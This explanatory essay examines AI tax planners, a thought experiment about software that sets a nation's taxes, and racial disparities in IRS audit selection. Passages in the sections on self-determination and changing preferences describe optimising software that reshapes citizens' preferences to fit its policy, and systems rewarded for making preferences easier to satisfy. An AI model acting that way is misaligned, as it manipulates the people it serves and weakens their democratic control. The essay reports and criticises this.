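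Some later results are hard to believe as forecasts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes work by Mi and colleagues in which a learned policy for 1,000 simulated households produced four times as much output per head as the Saez rates and nineteen times as much as the US schedule. Those gains occurred only in TaxAI, a simulator that its developers calibrated to US data. No change in tax rates could plausibly make the United States nineteen times richer, so the figure is mainly a reason to examine the simulator.

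TaxAI covers more of a real tax system. Its government learns to set public spending and taxes on income, wealth and consumption, according to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which adds a universal basic income. But researchers still use the older economy as a test. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests its new method there on four workers over 1,000 steps.

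### What an auditor could check

An auditor with the code for a tax planner could use simple arithmetic to work out each worker's tax from the schedule, and could check that the software calculates equality and productivity as its developers claim. Zheng and colleagues promised to release their simulation with sample training code, and Karten and colleagues log all of the simulated workers' actions so that outsiders can examine them.

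Rerunning the training would show whether it produces the same schedule each time. Zheng and colleagues repeated their main experiments ten times with different random numbers, and their gains held up statistically. Rawat points out that convergence in this literature means only that training has stopped changing the policy. It does not prove that the policy is the best one or show that the economy has reached a stable state. The staged training might also steer the planner towards one of several possible outcomes, and he notes that the papers do not test whether other starting points lead to different ones. He calls the result of *The AI Economist* "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because the ranking of tax schedules depends on how the researchers define welfare.

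Most of these systems define welfare in a mathematical formula, so an auditor can report that a planner maximises equality times productivity, and parliament can debate whether it should. *TaxAgent*, the exception, gives its planner figures for past equality and productivity but tells it to set the rates "that you consider best for society". The prompt also tells the model not to output its reasoning. Wang and colleagues present this as freedom from rigid assumptions about welfare, but it leaves an auditor with no stated objective to check the rates against and no record of the planner's reasons.

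The schedules from the other systems are also hard to explain. Zheng and colleagues write that their economies are too complex for them to give an intuitive explanation of the learned schedules. They regard the differences between schedules as evidence that the planner adapts well to its circumstances. That may be right, but it would not help a minister explain to parliament why people on middle incomes should face the highest rates. A minister using Saez's formula can point to G, a and e, and opponents can argue about each, but a minister using the learned schedule can say only that it scored best in a simulation. Karten and colleagues see an advantage in using language models for the planner and workers, because these models produce explanations in words. An auditor could read those explanations but would still need to test whether they match what drives the rates.

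The hardest thing to check is whether the simulation resembles the country. Zheng and colleagues tuned their simulated workers' skills to roughly match the spread of US incomes in 2018, and Karten and colleagues fitted theirs to 2023 census data. These are useful checks on the starting point, but a tax planner also needs the simulation to show how people respond when rates change. An auditor could test this by simulating a past reform and comparing the results with what taxpayers did. A simulation that passed could still be wrong about schedules unlike any that a country has tried, which are the kind such planners tend to find.

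Zheng and colleagues describe their results as "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy" and want future versions to use real data and produce policies that people can understand. They also warn that someone could manipulate a larger system to increase inequality and hide the decision behind the AI's results. To guard against this, they ask that any policy built on such simulations use code that outsiders can inspect.

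### Learning from real taxpayers

A government could avoid relying on an unrealistic simulation by experimenting on real taxpayers. The economist Maximilian Kasy and his co-authors have studied how to learn tax rates from such experiments. Researchers judge these methods by their regret, which is the welfare lost compared with using the best fixed rate from the start. For example, the best rate might produce 100 units of welfare in each round. If the government tries two rates that produce 90 and one that produces 70, its regret after three rounds is 10 + 10 + 30, or 50.

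Learning involves some regret, but with a good method total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If it grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, for example, total regret is 100 units after a thousand rounds, or 0.1 per round. After a million rounds it is 10,000 units, but only 0.01 per round.

Welfare is harder to learn about than revenue because the government can read its revenue from its accounts but cannot directly observe how much worse off a tax has made people. Under standard economic assumptions, it can calculate that loss from how much income people would earn at every rate between zero and the actual one. To judge a rate of 30 per cent, it therefore also needs to know how much they would earn at 10 and 20 per cent, even if it already suspects that those rates are too low.

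Live experiments with tax schedules are slow. A country that changes its income tax once a year would need a thousand years to run a thousand rounds. It could go faster by charging similar people different rates at the same time, but many would think that unfair. There are also moral objections to optimising taxes on people who have to live with the results.

None of the papers on simulated planners describes a government that sets its tax rates with one. The chapter on live uses of reinforcement learning in Rawat's survey covers fields such as online recommendations, advertising auctions, pricing and stock control, but not tax policy. A ministry might still have tried such a planner without publishing anything about it.

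The tax simulations that finance ministries use are mostly of another kind, called microsimulation models. One example is EUROMOD, which covers the countries of the European Union. These models start from records of real households, taken from surveys or tax returns. An official enters a proposal, such as raising the top rate from 40 to 45 per cent, and the software calculates each household's tax before and after the change. The results show how much revenue the change would raise and who would gain or lose.

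In the simplest version, analysts assume that nobody changes their behaviour in response. They can instead assume an elasticity, but then they have the same problem as anyone who uses Saez's formula. Still, a person proposed the 45 per cent rate, so an auditor can ask that person why. The auditor can also pick a household from the data and recalculate its tax by hand.

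## The argument that more control can deepen the problem

A finance ministry can use a microsimulation model to test a tax reform, but its staff still have to think of the reform. Mökander and Schroeder imagine a state that leaves this to software too. Unlike the AI Economist, which set taxes in a simulated economy, their imaginary system sets a real country's taxes, observes how people respond and sets them again. They use this system, which they do not recommend building, to ask what would be wrong with a government system that did exactly what its designers wanted. Their answer leads them to doubt some of the usual remedies for bad AI.

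### A country that lets software set its taxes

In the thought experiment, almost everyone in the country agrees that economic inequality should fall, and politicians argue only about how to reduce it. Mökander and Schroeder admit that this is highly unlikely. But without this assumption, readers could reject the system simply because they disagree with its goal.

Officials have to make three choices before they switch the system on, one of which is its goal. They might combine the Gini coefficient for incomes with a second measure for wealth, such as the Palma ratio, which divides the share of the richest tenth by the share of the poorest 40 per cent. A system designed only to reduce inequality could succeed by making everyone equally poor. Mökander and Schroeder therefore suggest a safeguard, such as the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible.

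Officials also choose which parts of the tax system the software may change. These could include what the state taxes, the rates, the exemptions and the credits. Mökander and Schroeder see good reasons to keep this list short, because the software ignores everything outside its goal and its explicit limits. If it could abolish the tax relief on gifts to charity, for example, it would do so to reduce inequality even slightly, regardless of the effect on charities.

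The remaining choice is what data to give the software. It would need records of income and wealth, and information about people's attitudes and behaviour. National averages would not be enough, because the software has to learn how particular people and groups respond to particular changes. Mökander and Schroeder think the country would have to make all payments digital and link them to a central database, which even Sweden has not done.

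The software then learns by experiment. It might cut the tax on second jobs for 50,000 low-paid workers and keep it unchanged for 50,000 similar workers. If payroll records show a few months later that the first group is earning more, the software extends the tax cut and tests another change. Mökander and Schroeder see a scientific advantage in this. The results of an ordinary policy trial may not hold in another place or decade, but this system tests each tax on the population that will pay it. They also acknowledge that the system treats the population as experimental subjects.

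They expect the software to change people's preferences as well as their tax bills. Research they cite found that voters often go against their own interests on tax. The software could use what it learns to bring people's preferences into line with the policy.

### What is wrong with the system if it works

Mökander and Schroeder argue that even if inequality fell as planned and nobody ever found an error, the system would still pursue equality at the expense of other political values, such as individual freedom. A family may want to live in an equal country but also to decide what happens to the farm it has built up. Parliaments make untidy compromises between such wishes and can revise those compromises after an election, whereas the software makes only the trade-offs in its formula.

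Officials could write freedom into the formula too, but the result would depend on whether they made it a goal or a constraint. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies could maximise profit while meeting agreed terms, such as a certain level of service in poor districts, or a public agency could maximise access while keeping to a budget. Both include access and money, but they can produce very different levels of access, because the best solution under a constraint tends to only just satisfy it. A tax system that maximised equality subject to a minimum of freedom would probably leave people with only that minimum.

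Mökander and Schroeder also fear that optimisation would override citizens' sense of what they owe one another. A nurse may think of her tax as her share of the cost of the local school. The software would set her bill partly by predicting her reaction to it, which treats her as a means to a better inequality figure. They draw on Immanuel Kant's idea that people should not value one another as mere means. They add that this affects only one part of life, so people could still value each other for other reasons.

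The same objection applies to existing tax policy, since Saez's formula also sets rates according to how strongly people react. Mökander and Schroeder themselves cite contrary evidence from Steinmo and D'Attoma (2021), who found that people tend to trust institutions and obey laws more where the rules are clear, coherent and consistently applied. A well-run tax system could therefore strengthen the sense of mutual obligation, although its rules would not be very clear if rates changed every few months.

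The last problem concerns self-determination. In theory, citizens choose a goal and science can tell them how to reach it. If the software also changes what they want, it influences the goal. The experiment began with a democratic consensus on equality. After twenty years of such taxes, a vote to keep the system would be weak evidence that people had freely chosen it, because the system would have helped form their opinions.

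### From successful systems to audits

Mökander and Schroeder contrast these problems with the harms of systems that fail. They cite, for example, a 2018 study in which Buolamwini and Gebru found that gender-recognition software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Companies quickly improved their products in response, but nobody could improve the imaginary tax system this way because it has no fault to repair.

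Their argument about control has roughly this form:

1. Some harms of government AI come from systems that fail, for example by discriminating or by leaking personal data.
2. Other harms come from systems that succeed, because they treat people impersonally, standardise decisions and centralise power.
3. Audits, transparency rules and careful engineering can reduce the harms of failure.
4. The drive to make systems fair, transparent and accountable rests on the same assumptions as rationalisation, namely that social life is calculable and that science can replace unjust rules with rational ones.
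5. Measures that rest on these assumptions strengthen rationalisation.
6. More control can therefore worsen the harms of success while it reduces the harms of failure.

The conclusion depends on the fifth step, that building fair, transparent and accountable systems also "imposes a cold, impersonal logic" on social relationships. Mökander and Schroeder state this step outright but word the conclusion more cautiously, saying that such measures "risk exacerbating" the problems.

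Proponents of this argument see Weber's iron cage as the eventual result of adding controls. As rules multiply, people lose room to decide things for themselves, even though each rule may be reasonable and nobody involved need be cruel or incompetent. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that the cage also holds officials. Weber's ideal civil servant carries out an order as if he agreed with it, and in return takes little or no blame for the result. A new audit checklist gives that official another rule to follow.

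Scholars disagree about whether AI belongs in this history. *Digital technologies, artificial intelligence, and bureaucratic transformation* notes that bureaucracies persist in many countries despite predictions that technology would end them, and uses Weber to explain why. *How government and AI cannot be allied* rejects the picture of a public bureaucracy as a machine that runs on procedures, because that picture leaves out democratic values and human decisions.

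Schmitz and Bryson cite Mökander and Schroeder and agree that AI can continue rationalisation, but they mostly welcome this because complete, searchable records of who decided what would make an office easier to hold to account. They would allow AI only where a human remains responsible and staff can verify that the software works, which does not require understanding its inner workings. If software highlights where two documents conflict, for example, a person can read both and see whether it is right. It would be hard for the imaginary tax system to pass this test, because nobody can tell that a rate of 23 per cent is the best one by looking at it.

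Whether a tool succeeds or fails also depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose the risk model that picked out the electrician tends to select small traders because their returns are quick to check. The model works if the tax office asked it to find as many errors as possible per hour of staff time, but it fails if the law requires equal treatment of different trades. Some harms of success therefore become harms of failure once a legislature adopts a stricter standard, and an auditor can then look for them.

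### Rule by software instead of rule by officials

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that impersonal treatment has a value of its own. They start from the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere with the slave's choices whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination, which he defines as an agent's capacity to interfere intentionally and arbitrarily with someone's choices. People are free of it when they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

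An official with discretion has some of a master's power. Sparks and Jayaram use the example of police searches that require "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens had an equal say in adopting this standard and can contest searches afterwards, a person stopped on the street still depends on how one officer interprets a vague phrase. Software has no will or moods, so nobody has to flatter it, and although it may misapply a rule, it cannot do so in bad faith.

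Software can still carry out the will of the people who commissioned it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that software is already an improvement, because its designers have to set criteria in advance and cannot adjust them for a particular person. The two authors also require that elected representatives, or people they authorise, put the system in place, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that it gives weight only to factors everyone could accept. A bank's loan algorithm might fail all of these conditions and encode the bankers' interests.

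Government software can fail them too. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes an Arkansas system that decided how much home care disabled people received under Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. It reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems", and it left severely disabled people alone for hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine. Agency officials admitted they did not know how it worked, and a federal court ordered the agency to stop using it. These patients no longer depended on an official's mood, but they found it almost impossible to get the software's decisions changed. An audit could have checked whether staff could explain the decisions and whether appeals worked, so here more control would have protected the freedom that Sparks and Jayaram value.

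Their argument supports automating a fixed tax code better than it supports the imaginary system. They quote Frank Lovett, another theorist of this kind of freedom, who says that public rules let people "know exactly where they stand" and plan their lives. The nurse cannot plan if the software may change her rate next quarter or put her in a trial group.

Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone would feel uneasy about a machine passing a prison sentence, even a perfectly just one. They think this is because people can blame a human judge, who may feel the blame, but cannot sensibly resent a program. People could blame its designer, but the designer can claim not to have foreseen the case. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much this matters, because it may be enough that citizens can criticise the system.

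### Lenient officials and harsh laws

Mökander and Schroeder accept that automation deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law. But they argue that chance, patchy enforcement and officials' discretion have softened the effect of laws until now. If software enforced every rule completely, people might find they disliked the rules. The warnings that Dutch police officers once gave speeding drivers were a small example of this discretion. Such leniency matters more when a rule is severe, as when Dutch authorities later made parents repay a whole childcare benefit over a small shortfall.

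The argument includes no evidence on how often discretion softens a rule and how often it makes one harsher. Dutch grant officials in the 1960s used their discretion in both directions. People who know how to talk to officials probably receive more than their share of leniency. Complete enforcement might also get a bad law repealed sooner, because it would affect people with influence.

Schmitz and Bryson make a more convincing case for discretion, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. He argues that discretion is beneficial because officials have different moral outlooks. One official may be strict and another generous, while a third questions an instruction or reports wrongdoing, and together they correct one another's mistakes. Software that handles every case the same way removes this variety, and making the software more powerful does not restore it. Schmitz and Bryson warn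 that a bureaucracy could then lose some of its ability to resist extreme policies, even lawful ones. Auditors could partly assess this risk by checking how often officials still overrule the software and what happens to those who do.

### How an audit could make things worse

Mökander and Schroeder's argument is weakest where it moves from shared assumptions to greater harm. Police and courts both assume that people can follow written rules, yet courts often restrain the police. So audits deepen the problem only if they do something that adds to the harm.

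Audits might deepen the problem in several ways. A clean audit can make a harsh policy look respectable. Auditors also want criteria they can check, so an office may replace its staff's judgement with fixed rules, which would be a case of what Power called colonisation. An audit may also improve the enforcement of a bad rule. Suppose 100,000 people have broken an unjust rule, and an office using a risk model finds 60,000 of them and wrongly accuses 10,000 others. After an audit, the office improves the model, finds 80,000 and wrongly accuses only 2,000. The audit has spared 8,000 innocent people but exposed another 20,000 people to an unjust penalty.

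Mökander and Schroeder do not work out any of these mechanisms, and only evidence can show how common they are. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) provides some evidence about one transparency measure, Canada's first federal AI register. The government published the register in November 2025, and it covers 409 systems at 42 organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues coded what the entries disclosed about data, uncertainty, staff training and human judgement.

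The register's entries focus on technical capabilities and efficiency, and rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. Some openly describe a system as a pilot, but others present error-prone work, such as checking identity documents, as settled, and many do not mention uncertainty. Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" and risks offering "visibility without contestability".

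This partly supports the worry about respectability, but Das and colleagues studied the register's text, not its effects, so they cannot show that the register made anyone less likely to challenge a decision. They also want better registers rather than fewer of them, and they could criticise the entries only because the government had published them.

Mökander and Schroeder end by asking for safeguards that ensure the state carries out democratic aims consistently and transparently, through a fair and impersonal bureaucracy. This request is hard to reconcile with a general suspicion of control. Their argument is more persuasive as a warning that a government can pass every check on fairness and transparency and still have a harmful policy.

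### Taxes that change what people want

The objection about self-determination depends on the software changing people's preferences. The Gini coefficient doesn't measure what people want, so a system that tracks only inequality gets no direct reward for changing opinions. Mökander and Schroeder gave their system data on attitudes and assumed that it would use the data to influence people, but a parliament could refuse to supply such data.

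Even then, the software might change attitudes without anyone intending it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one tax schedule immediately lowers the Gini coefficient to 0.36 and keeps it there. Another lowers it to only 0.38 in the first year, but people gradually come to see tax evasion as shameful, and over the next four years the figure falls to 0.37, 0.35, 0.34 and 0.33. Software that minimizes the first year's figure picks the first schedule, while software that minimizes the five-year average picks the second, because 0.354 is lower than 0.36. The five-year software has chosen the taxes that change people's attitudes, although it has no data on attitudes and its goal does not mention them.

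Some goals reward a system more directly for influencing people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) cites earlier work showing that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. In *LLM Economist*, simulated workers lost utility when they were dissatisfied with their taxes. A government that used such a measure on real people would reward its software for making them content with bad taxes. Designers can avoid some of this by specifying whether a person's past, present or future preferences count, but somebody has to defend the consequences of each choice.

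Human politicians also use taxes to change behaviour. According to research that Mökander and Schroeder cite, the United States does so to an unusual extent. The imaginary software would do it with detailed data on individuals, and no politician would have proposed the particular change. An auditor could still check factors that make influence more likely, such as the period over which the software measures success, the levers it controls and its access to data on attitudes.

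### Auditing the goal

Mökander and Schroeder concede that optimisation has one large democratic benefit. It forces a government to state its goals exactly, because a programmer cannot implement a minister's promise of "fair taxes" without a formula. Most citizens could not follow how the software works, but they can argue about whether the country should aim for equal incomes or equal opportunities. The public gets this benefit only if the government publishes the formula, and transparency is one of the things that Mökander and Schroeder suspect of making matters worse.

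An auditor could examine much of the software's goal. Laufer and colleagues find value choices in all three parts of an optimisation: the objective, the decisions the software may make and the constraints on them. If parliament had voted to reduce inequality of both income and wealth, an auditor could report that the formula measures only income. The auditor could also run a simulation with different goals and show parliament how much output the country would give up for each gain in equality.

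Laufer and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot tell from the model alone whether somebody left a value out through carelessness or on purpose. The auditor needs emails, minutes and interviews to find out. A formula can also hide the question of who should be in charge. When an optimisation sets the size of a fine, it treats the fine as a single number and skips the process by which officials would normally argue about it. The formula for the imaginary tax system likewise leaves out the question of whether software should set taxes at all.

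No audit can settle how much freedom a country should give up for equality. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) observes that technical approaches to policy reach their limits when people disagree about what the problem is, and argues for deliberation instead. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) treats finding out which consequences the public wants as an ordinary task of administration. With a fixed formula, officials do this only once, when they write it. An auditor can tell parliament that the formula no longer matches what voters say they want, but only parliament can decide whether to change it.

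## How the US tax agency chose whom to examine

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, uses software to pick many of the returns it examines. The software has no data on race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS examined Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They traced much of the gap to the kind of error the agency wanted the software to find. An earlier version of the study was a working paper (Elzayn and colleagues, 2023), and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version (Elzayn and colleagues, 2025).

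### Examinations by post

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) tops up the earnings of people on low and middle incomes. It is refundable, so if the credit is larger than the tax someone owes, the government pays out the difference. In 2014, the year the study mostly covers, the credit was worth up to $496 for a worker without children and up to $6,143 for a worker with three or more. A qualifying child generally has to be a relative who is under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student, and who lives with the claimant for more than half the year. About 19 per cent of taxpayers claimed the credit.

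Many people get the EITC's rules wrong. In recent years, at least 40 per cent of the IRS's examinations of individuals have been of returns that claim the credit. The agency conducts 94 per cent of these by post. A letter might ask for proof that a child lived with the taxpayer. In about two-thirds of cases, the IRS holds back the refund until the examination closes. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the agency generally disallows the claim. An examination by post takes a taxpayer about 30 hours, according to an earlier estimate that Elzayn and colleagues use.

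A program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns that the IRS examined for 2014. It combines fixed rules with risk scores, which draw on the returns and on other records such as birth certificates and child custody decisions. No examiner reviews its selections.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Tax returns do not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues used each filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to calculate the probability that the filer was Black.

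The calculation starts from the share of the population that is Black and adjusts it for the filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose the share is 12 per cent, which means odds of 12 to 88, or 0.136. Suppose also that the first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname is three times as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the neighbourhood. The odds become 0.136 × 2 × 3 × 4, or about 3.27, which is a probability of 77 per cent.

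Multiplying the clues assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. Elzayn and colleagues concede that this is probably false. Relatives often share a surname and live near each other, for example. They had all three clues for 73 per cent of returns and used whichever ones were available for the rest.

To check the probabilities, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which records the race that voters report. On average the probabilities were fairly accurate, but they were a poor way to label individuals. Labelling everyone with a probability of at least 50 per cent as Black would have missed 32 per cent of the Black taxpayers, and about 35 per cent of the people labelled as Black would not have been Black.

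### A low estimate and a high one

Elzayn and colleagues therefore used the probabilities, rather than a label for each taxpayer, to calculate low and high estimates of the gap. A made-up example shows how this works.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 10,000 taxpayers. Everyone in group A has an 80 per cent probability of being Black, and everyone in group B has a 20 per cent probability. In group A, the tax office examines 10 per cent of Black taxpayers and 4 per cent of the others. In group B, it examines 8 per cent and 2 per cent. Across both groups, it examines 9.6 per cent of Black taxpayers and 2.4 per cent of the others, so the true gap is 7.2 percentage points. The researchers know only that it examined 880 people in group A and 320 in group B.

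The low estimate comes from dividing each examination according to the probabilities. An examination in group A counts as 0.8 of an examination of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of an examination of someone else. The resulting rates are 7.7 and 4.3 per cent, a gap of only 3.4 points. This estimate is too low because Black taxpayers faced more than their share of the examinations within each group.

The high estimate comes from a straight line drawn through the results. The examination rate rises from 3.2 to 8.8 per cent as the probability of being Black rises from 20 to 80 per cent. Extending the line from 0 to 100 per cent gives a gap of 9.3 percentage points. This is too high because people in group A are examined more often than people of the same race in group B, perhaps because group A is poorer, and the estimate includes that difference in the racial gap.

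The true gap lies between the two estimates if both these patterns exist in the real data. Elzayn and colleagues found both among the North Carolina voters, for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. For people who did not claim the EITC, they lacked evidence that the high estimate was an upper limit.

The researchers also measured the gap directly in North Carolina, using the race that voters reported. It was 0.84 percentage points, or 1.28 after they weighted the sample to resemble the whole country. Both figures fall within their national range of 0.81 to 1.34 points.

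### Who faced more examinations

The national figures cover about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS examined about 780,000, or 0.53 per cent. On the low estimate, it examined 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others. On the high estimate, the rates were 1.71 and 0.36 per cent. The researchers found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

About a fifth of the gap in examination rates between Black and other taxpayers arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS examined EITC claimants of any race more than four times as often as other people. About 70 per cent of the gap arose among EITC claimants, because the IRS examined Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Under other ways of dividing up the gap, that share ranges from 32 to 83 per cent.

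The difference was especially large among unmarried men who claimed children. It came almost entirely from mail audits, while in-person audit rates were roughly equal.

Elzayn and colleagues grouped claimants by how much tax they had underpaid and found that the IRS had examined Black claimants at a higher rate in every group. Differences in underpayment therefore do not fully explain why Black claimants faced more examinations.

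The researchers are confident that the IRS did not treat identical EITC returns differently by race, because software chose most of the returns that were audited and race was not an input. An auditor who checked only whether the software ignored race would have found nothing wrong.

### Probability, dollars and credits

Suppose one tax return has an 80 per cent chance of containing a $1,000 error and another has a 10 per cent chance of containing a $20,000 error. A model that ranks returns by the probability of an error puts the first return on top. A model that ranks them by expected dollars multiplies each amount by its probability, which gives $800 for the first return and $2,000 for the second, so it puts the second on top.

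*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS's models have historically predicted whether taxpayers misreported. The study found that predicting how many dollars they misreported instead would shift examinations towards people with higher incomes and raise more revenue.

A manager may still prefer to rank returns by the probability of an error, because fewer examinations then end without finding one. The share of examinations that find no error is called the no-change rate. In the 2023 working paper, Elzayn and colleagues listed minimising this rate among the policies that tend to increase examinations of Black taxpayers.

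The later version of the study draws a weaker conclusion. Ranking by probability rather than dollars raised the audit rate for Black claimants relative to others in models built to detect all unpaid tax, but it narrowed the gap in models built to detect only wrongly claimed credits. Since the IRS was mainly looking for wrongly claimed credits, ranking by probability does not appear to explain the racial gap.

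The kind of error the model counts matters more. Suppose a woman wrongly claims $4,000 in credits for a nephew who lives elsewhere, and a self-employed builder hides so much income that he seems to qualify for the EITC. The builder owes $20,000, including $3,000 in credit he should not have received. A model that counts all unpaid tax ranks him first, but one that counts only credits ranks the woman first because it leaves out the other $17,000 he owes.

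According to public documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who do not qualify for refundable credits. In this it resembles the model that picks the woman.

### What other objectives would have done

The IRS examines a small random sample of returns almost line by line for research. Unlike ordinary examinations, these can be used to estimate what the IRS would have found with a different model. Elzayn and colleagues had 71,878 of these research examinations from 2010 to 2014. Among the returns that claimed the EITC, they simulated choosing 1.45 per cent for examination, the share of EITC returns that the IRS examined in 2014.

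Researchers ranked tax returns either by the amount of refundable credits wrongly claimed or by total unpaid tax. They did each ranking twice, once with a machine-learning model's predictions and once with the true amounts, which a real tax office could not know in advance.

| Basis for ranking EITC returns | Black claimants examined | Other claimants examined | Unpaid tax found per year | Cost of examiners' time per year |
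|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| True credit errors | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| True unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

On the low estimate, the IRS actually audited about 3.0 per cent of Black claimants and 1.0 per cent of others in 2014. Ranking claimants by predicted credit errors produced rates close to these. Ranking them by predicted unpaid tax gave Black claimants the lower rate and found about $1.8 billion more per year, although that figure does not allow for appeals or for debts that the IRS never collects.

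The objective has this effect because the groups tend to make different errors. On the low estimate, about 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns wrongly included a child, compared with 16 per cent of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues did not investigate the reasons, but they suggest that lower marriage rates contribute. The rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help to support. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

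The objective accounts for only part of the gap. Even a perfect ranking by credit errors would have produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap, estimated the same way, was about 2.0 points. Prediction errors probably explain some of the difference. Errors in the IRS's measure of which children were ineligible raised the examination rate for Black claimants. Fathers are also harder to verify when the birth certificate does not name them, and the agency's birth certificate data lacked information about the father for 54 per cent of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37 per cent on other claimants' returns.

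In one simulation, the researchers removed six inputs that were distributed unevenly by race. The model still found about as much unpaid tax, and the racial gap in audits was substantially smaller. The researchers do not claim that removing the same inputs would work for the IRS, whose model differs from theirs.

The case therefore includes both harms that Mökander and Schroeder distinguish. Better data might correct the prediction errors, but a perfectly accurate search for wrongly claimed credits would still select more Black claimants.

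### The agency's response

IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel replied to the findings in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the chair of the Senate Finance Committee, on 15 May 2023. He said the agency did not and would not consider race, according to the text in Tax Notes' *Werfel, Wyden Discuss Fixing Racial Disparities in Audit Rates* (2023). But he accepted that the IRS might be examining Black taxpayers more often than their share of the population would suggest. L.A. Focus' *Report Finds Blacks Audited Three to Five Times More Than Non-Black Taxpayers* quotes him as saying that the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". The Washington Times (2023) reported that he promised changes before the next year's filing deadline.

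Thomas Hertz, an IRS economist who co-wrote the study, repeated the analysis with three other IRS officials. They confirmed the main finding and found it relatively stable over time, according to Thomson Reuters' *How the tax world has responded to Stanford's study*.

According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel*, Werfel told Wyden that the agency had begun to change its selection algorithms. It was also moving enforcement staff from low-income taxpayers towards high earners, partnerships and large corporations.

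In *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the no-change rate was one of the four objectives behind the IRS's plans for examining credit claims. GAO recommended calculating the rate without default cases, which the IRS closes because the taxpayer has not replied. For example, the IRS might examine 100 returns, find errors on 45, find nothing wrong on 15 and receive no reply about 40. The no-change rate is 15 per cent if the 40 defaults count as successes, but 25 per cent without them. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, and that a missing reply does not necessarily mean the claim was wrong.

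The study's measurements end with returns for 2018, so they cannot show whether the gap fell after Werfel's promises. More recent figures on income give some reason to doubt that it did. Daniel Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that examinations still focused overwhelmingly on those two groups. The agency opened 26 per cent fewer examinations of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that by January 2026 the agency had lost almost 10,000 examination and collection staff since fiscal 2024, leaving 17,517.

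The IRS has meanwhile expanded its use of AI to choose which returns to audit. Sahadi (2026) writes in *What are your chances of being audited* that this could increase audits, especially those done by mail. These reports do not measure the racial gap. But the change Werfel described needs experienced examiners for complicated business returns, and the agency now has fewer of them.

### Objections to the study and to changing the objective

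Elzayn and colleagues estimated race instead of observing it, which makes the size of the gap uncertain but is unlikely to have created it. They repeated the calculation in several other ways, including one that used only addresses, and their estimates of the gap ran from 0.70 to 1.74 percentage points. Derby and colleagues (2024) independently confirmed a gap among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments. Elzayn and colleagues counted everyone who is not Black together, so their study provides less evidence about other racial groups.

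Cost is a more serious objection to changing the objective. Examining an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in examiners' time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. In the simulations, ranking by predicted unpaid tax raised the share of such returns from 3 to 93 per cent. Examinations found about $177 per dollar of examiners' time when returns were ranked by predicted credit errors, but only $31 when they were ranked by predicted unpaid tax. A manager with a fixed budget might reasonably choose the cheaper examinations.

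The choice would be different if the government could increase the budget. Selecting returns by predicted unpaid tax instead of predicted credit errors cost an extra $121 million and found an extra $1.8 billion, or about $15 for each extra dollar spent. If costs are based on the much longer hours that examiners spend on research examinations, the figure is about $6. Neither calculation includes the cost of appeals, lawsuits or collection. Elzayn and colleagues also tested a compromise that kept the share of business returns at its existing level. With that limit, ranking by unpaid tax selected more Black claimants than without it, but still fewer than ranking by credit errors.

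Congress also has reasons to worry about wrongly paid credits. From 2006 to 2008, the IRS estimated that 42 to 49 per cent of returns claiming the EITC did so incorrectly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the IRS improperly paid 26.5 per cent of refundable credit money in 2025, or about $28.1 billion, up from 21.9 per cent in 2024. Heavy enforcement of the EITC goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding and the Clinton administration agreed to stricter checks.

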